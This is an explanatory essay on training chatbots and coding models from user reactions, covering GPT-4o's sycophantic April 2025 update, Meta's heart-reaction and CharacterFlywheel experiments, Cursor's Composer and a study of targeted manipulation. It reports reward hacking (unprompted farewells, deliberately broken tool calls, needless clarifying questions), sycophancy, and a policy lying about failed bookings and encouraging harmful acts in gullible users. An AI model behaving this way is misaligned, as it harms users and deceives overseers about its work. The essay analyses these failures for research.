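In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

Earlier projects had paid labelers to follow written instructions. These judgments came from customers, who were using the product for purposes of their own.

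### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suggests in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

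Changes that look safe separately can add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 to the flattering response's score. With any one change, the flattering response still scores 0.6 lower, so training discourages flattery. With all three, it scores 0.2 higher, and training makes flattery more common.

In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI writes that each change "may have played a part", with user feedback "likely amplifying the shift". Neither of its two posts about the episode gives the weight of the new signal or compares versions trained with and without it. In the earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training, so it is unclear how much of the signal was new.

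Before release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

The trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against this kind of overlap in 2019.

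The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI was concerned enough to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

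### Reactions without instructions

Labelers judge every output and usually compare two responses to the same prompt, whereas users normally see one response and don't react to it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of the chatbot Meta AI put a "love" reaction on about 0.1% of its messages. Written replies are more common but rarely express a judgment. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

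The few users who react to responses may want something different from the rest. Suppose 90 users out of 100 find response A slightly better than response B but would not react to either. The other ten prefer B, and one of them would put a heart on it. Labelers drawn from these 100 users would choose A 90% of the time, but a reward model trained on hearts would favor B.

Users also have a personal stake in the answer. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may already have decided, and may give a thumbs-up for support rather than for good advice. Paid labelers' choices already favored agreement to some extent, even though most of the conversations they judged had no consequences for their own lives. Users plausibly favor agreement more strongly, but OpenAI's posts include no measurement of the difference.

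Users have no labeling instructions, so they can also mark down a response for doing what the developer wanted. Peng and colleagues found that users sometimes objected when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. The team corrected 572 such labels in a training set of about 186,000. The table shows how often their smaller reward model scored the right response higher, with and without the corrections.

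| Test pairs | With corrections | Without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive request, refusal is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless request, helpful answer is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model learned to score almost any answer above a refusal. The corrections fixed most of that but made the model worse on harmless requests, which suggests that a few hundred labels can change how it scores refusals in general.

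User signals also have advantages. Users know what they needed, and Han and colleagues argue that paid labelers who follow guidelines may not represent them. Peng and colleagues' reward models did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. Their larger model also scored 69.7% on a test in which superficial style favors the wrong response, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues think their model did better on this test because users complain about answers that are long but wrong.

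### Love reactions and goodbyes

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI a week later, although this correlation does not show that the hearted responses caused them to keep using it. The training set contained a million responses, a tenth of which had hearts.

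The team then trained three versions of a policy with 70 billion parameters. The rewards for helpfulness and safety, fitted to labelers' judgments, were the same for all three, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered about a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
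| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on difficult prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Training on hearts made the policy more cheerful, and also made it say goodbye more often and ask about half as many follow-up questions. At a weight of 0.3, the policy sometimes said goodbye in every message, for instance when a user kept typing gibberish. Han and colleagues report no visible exploitation of the reward at 0.1, but in one of their examples, that version of the policy answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

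In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Users tended to leave hearts as they finished a conversation, so a heart on a farewell may have been thanks for the conversation before it. No user had compared a response that said goodbye with one that didn't. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and training with it led the language model to say goodbye to users who had just started a conversation.

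The farewells probably earned few of the additional hearts. If messages containing "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart (0.2% instead of 0.1%), the increase in such messages would explain only about 7% of the rise in hearts at a weight of 0.3. The warmer tone probably explains more, since the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may really have preferred warmth. Users therefore seem to have rewarded the tone, while the reward model favored the misplaced goodbyes.

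Hearts also remained very rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.128% is one more heart in about 3,600 messages, while the fall in helpfulness was an average over a whole set of prompts. Han and colleagues describe that fall as 16%, but the percentage has no fixed meaning because only differences between scores matter. For a typical pair of responses, the gap of 0.25 points corresponds to a 56% preference for the policy trained without hearts. This loss is modest, but it does not fit the paper's statement that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

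The researchers addressed this by lowering the weight on hearts. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response scores well on helpfulness, which would allow the model to say goodbye when a user is leaving but not when a user says hello.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta relied less on user signals in another product, which lets people create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind it. Meta tested seven internally before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by the spring of 2025.

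Trained labelers provided the main reward for reinforcement learning. They read a character's description and a conversation, then chose the more engaging of two responses. The team also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep, and the team used them to help select good responses as examples for supervised training.

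Nie and colleagues found four biases that made user signals unsuitable as a direct reward:

| Bias | What happened | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skipped early clarifying questions and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer | Answer at length instead of asking |
| Ending bias | Thumbs-ups clustered at the end of chats, among thanks, good-nights and flattery | Flatter people and say farewell |
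| Uneven ratios | The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation | Recognize the use instead of judging the response |
| Confounding context | Reactions reflected satisfaction with earlier turns | Score the mood of the conversation |

Nie and colleagues say that the ending bias reproduces the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The comparison is reasonable, but OpenAI did not trace its problem to the ends of conversations, and wishing someone good night is a much milder fault than encouraging a rash decision.

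The first two biases give a policy something to exploit, because a response can be longer or more flattering. The other two work differently. In this project, reinforcement learning held the conversation fixed and changed only the last response. If a romantic conversation adds a constant c(x) to the score of every possible response, the best policy from the opening section becomes

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) + c(x)) / β )

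The factor exp(c(x)/β) is the same for every response y, so it cancels in the rescaling. Such a bias can make a reward model look accurate on a mixed set of conversations without improving its ranking of two responses to the same person.

A user signal can still affect which conversations enter the training data. To build its supervised examples, Meta generated several responses to each prompt and kept the best one only if its score passed a threshold. If that score included a user signal, conversations that attract thumbs-ups would pass more often. Nie and colleagues saw a related distortion in their main reward model, which gave lower scores to long conversations. When they looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with low average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, so they instead chose prompts whose responses varied widely in score.

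### The failure of version 12

Meta judged each release by two measures of engagement over seven days. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the product, so someone active on three days of seven contributes 3/7. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it at all. Depth can rise just because light users leave, so it needs to be read alongside breadth.

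The table compares these results with win rates from the reward model. A win rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model rated the new version's response higher than the old version's.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
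| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst engagement results. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the policy to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. This is over-optimization, as in the 2020 summarization experiments. The drop in depth was barely statistically significant, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, but version 12 clearly did not produce a gain like version 11's.

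It is much less clear that user signals caused version 12's failure. Both win rates come from preference models, which learned from labelers' choices. "User traffic" refers to conversations with users, not their reactions. The main explanation given for the failure is overfitting of the reward model, with no mention of thumbs or continued chats. Nie and colleagues link the failure to user signals only later, after listing the four biases, when they cite it as a further reason not to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning. This suggests that version 12 had used user signals that way, but the paper never says so, and it reports no version trained identically except without those signals.

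Their new safety rule does not quite match the results either. They recommend keeping win rates below 65% and write that versions 13 to 15 did so, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any release. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. In this small sample, the gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the other versions in the table.

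In one test, the team trained the same starting model on prompts from either recent chats or chats with older versions. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This supports frequent updates, although the reward still came mainly from labelers.

### Length, emoji and stock phrases

Nie and colleagues tried to keep the reward model from exploiting style. Before training it, they filtered out comparisons in which the two responses differed too much in length or number of emoji. They also tracked features such as length, lists and phrases like "I feel like" in chosen and rejected responses, and checked whether each stage of training increased these features.

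The team had to correct some faults directly. "OMG" appeared in 4.14% of responses, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from supervised examples and from the conversations used as prompts, which cut repeated phrases by 60% in real use. Other responses repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the team penalized long responses and changed how two training methods handled the end-of-response marker. These loops became 57.8% less common. Average length fell from 52 tokens in version 1 to 45 in version 15, whereas earlier RLHF work had produced padded responses.

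The increase in emoji was harder to explain. The researchers removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emoji directly. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so they now clean the prompts too. This explanation is plausible, but the reward model may also have favored excited wording that tends to come with emoji. Repeating the run with emoji removed from the prompts would have helped separate the two explanations.

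The report is also inconsistent about emoji use over time. Its text describes a sharp increase in versions 11 and 12 and links it to version 12's poor engagement, but its detailed results show emoji in 15.9% and 16.7% of those versions' responses, down from 20.2% in version 10 and 27.8% in version 1. The text and the detailed results may be based on different sets of prompts, but the published numbers do not support emoji as an explanation for version 12's poor engagement.

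### When engagement is the goal

Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement, so engagement was the true reward, and a chatbot that gets people to write more has learned the intended behavior. Version 12 failed because people wrote less. A version that led lonely users to spend their evenings chatting would have succeeded by the same measures, whether or not those users were better off.

The researchers describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being. They tested whether characters followed their instructions, whether responses were safe, how they sounded and how much people used the product. They report no measure of well-being, so their results cannot show whether engagement and well-being moved together.

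Which behaviors count as faults also depends on the signal. Rewarding hearts encouraged goodbyes, which Han and colleagues regarded as exploitation partly because they could reduce long-term engagement. Rewarding continued chats creates the opposite incentive. The ten-minute rule counts against a response when the person gets what they need and leaves, but in its favor when they write back to complain, so a policy that learned to delay people's departure would look like an improvement.

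For products like this, looking only for unintended behaviors is too narrow a test. A behavior can serve the developer and please users at the time, but leave them worse off in a way that doesn't show up in their reactions or in a week of usage data.

### A coding model that avoided risky edits

Unlike people looking for company, programmers usually want code that works. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how they respond. The post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 26, 2026), describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. The company had already used similar training for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online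 RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that the team learned from which suggestions users accepted.

The 2019 summarization team could not have paid for live labels on this scale. In a comparison run on real users, training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

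The training also produced two unwanted behaviors. One involved the tool calls Composer makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues write that it did so deliberately, but training could produce this without any plan. Suppose that on an impossible task the policy attempts an edit 95% of the time and makes a broken call 5% of the time. Training penalizes the failed edits and ignores the broken calls. If the weight on edits halves while the weight on broken calls stays the same, broken calls rise to about 10% of attempts. A second halving raises them to 17%, and a fifth to 63%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

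The other behavior, asking clarifying questions, was harder to spot because it is often desirable. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing any. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never penalized further questions. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

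The broken calls and excessive questions came from how Cursor turned users' behavior into a reward, particularly how it scored cases with no reaction, and not from anything users had asked for. Meta's thumbs-up data, by contrast, discouraged clarifying questions because users seldom rewarded them, and neither company's signal measured whether a question was worth asking.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make exploitation harder to hide, since people trying to get work done will notice it. This is convincing when a model stops editing, but less so when an edit contains a hidden bug. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, while the bug may remain in the code for months, so the edit may count as a success. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment also struggled to spot bugs in programs that passed every simple test they tried.

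### Targeting the users who can be misled

A policy usually has no information about the labeler who will judge its output, but a conversation can reveal a lot about a user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a policy can use this information. Language models simulated all the users, writing their messages and supplying their feedback.

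The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that had already received safety training. In each round they collected conversations, labeled especially good and bad ones to simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and retrained the policy on the results. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The policy encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted support for it, and agreed with extreme political views. In another task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

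In one test, 2% of the users in therapy-like chats rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave suitable advice to nearly everyone else.

Even a group this small can matter if the policy can recognize its members. Suppose encouragement raises the reward from the 2% by g points and lowers the reward from everyone else by h points. A policy that can't tell the two groups apart gains only if 0.02g exceeds 0.98h, so g has to be more than 49 times h. A policy that can recognize the 2% gains from any positive g, because it can treat everyone else normally. The size of the group then affects how soon training finds the behavior, but not whether the behavior increases reward. Anonymous labelers are therefore a somewhat safer source of reward, because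 a policy can exploit only weaknesses that are common among them, unless they chat with it themselves, as Anthropic's did.

Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of traveling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

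Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were susceptible. Averaging over all users would also have hidden most of the harm, which is a weakness of trials like the one OpenAI relied on for GPT-4o.

These results show that the incentive exists and that a model can learn to exploit it through a simple training method. They don't show how common the problem is in real products. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful advice, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They did find similar behavior in other models of up to 27 billion parameters. A test with real people would raise ethical problems, since it would mean giving vulnerable users harmful advice to see whether they liked it.

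Williams and colleagues recommend checking outputs on the kinds of conversations used in training, because general tests can miss behavior that only certain users trigger. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In October 2025, it added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report published in September 2026, includes tests built from difficult real conversations and a rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. The card's section on data and training describes how the model learns to reason by reinforcement learning but does not mention thumbs-ups or any other user signal.
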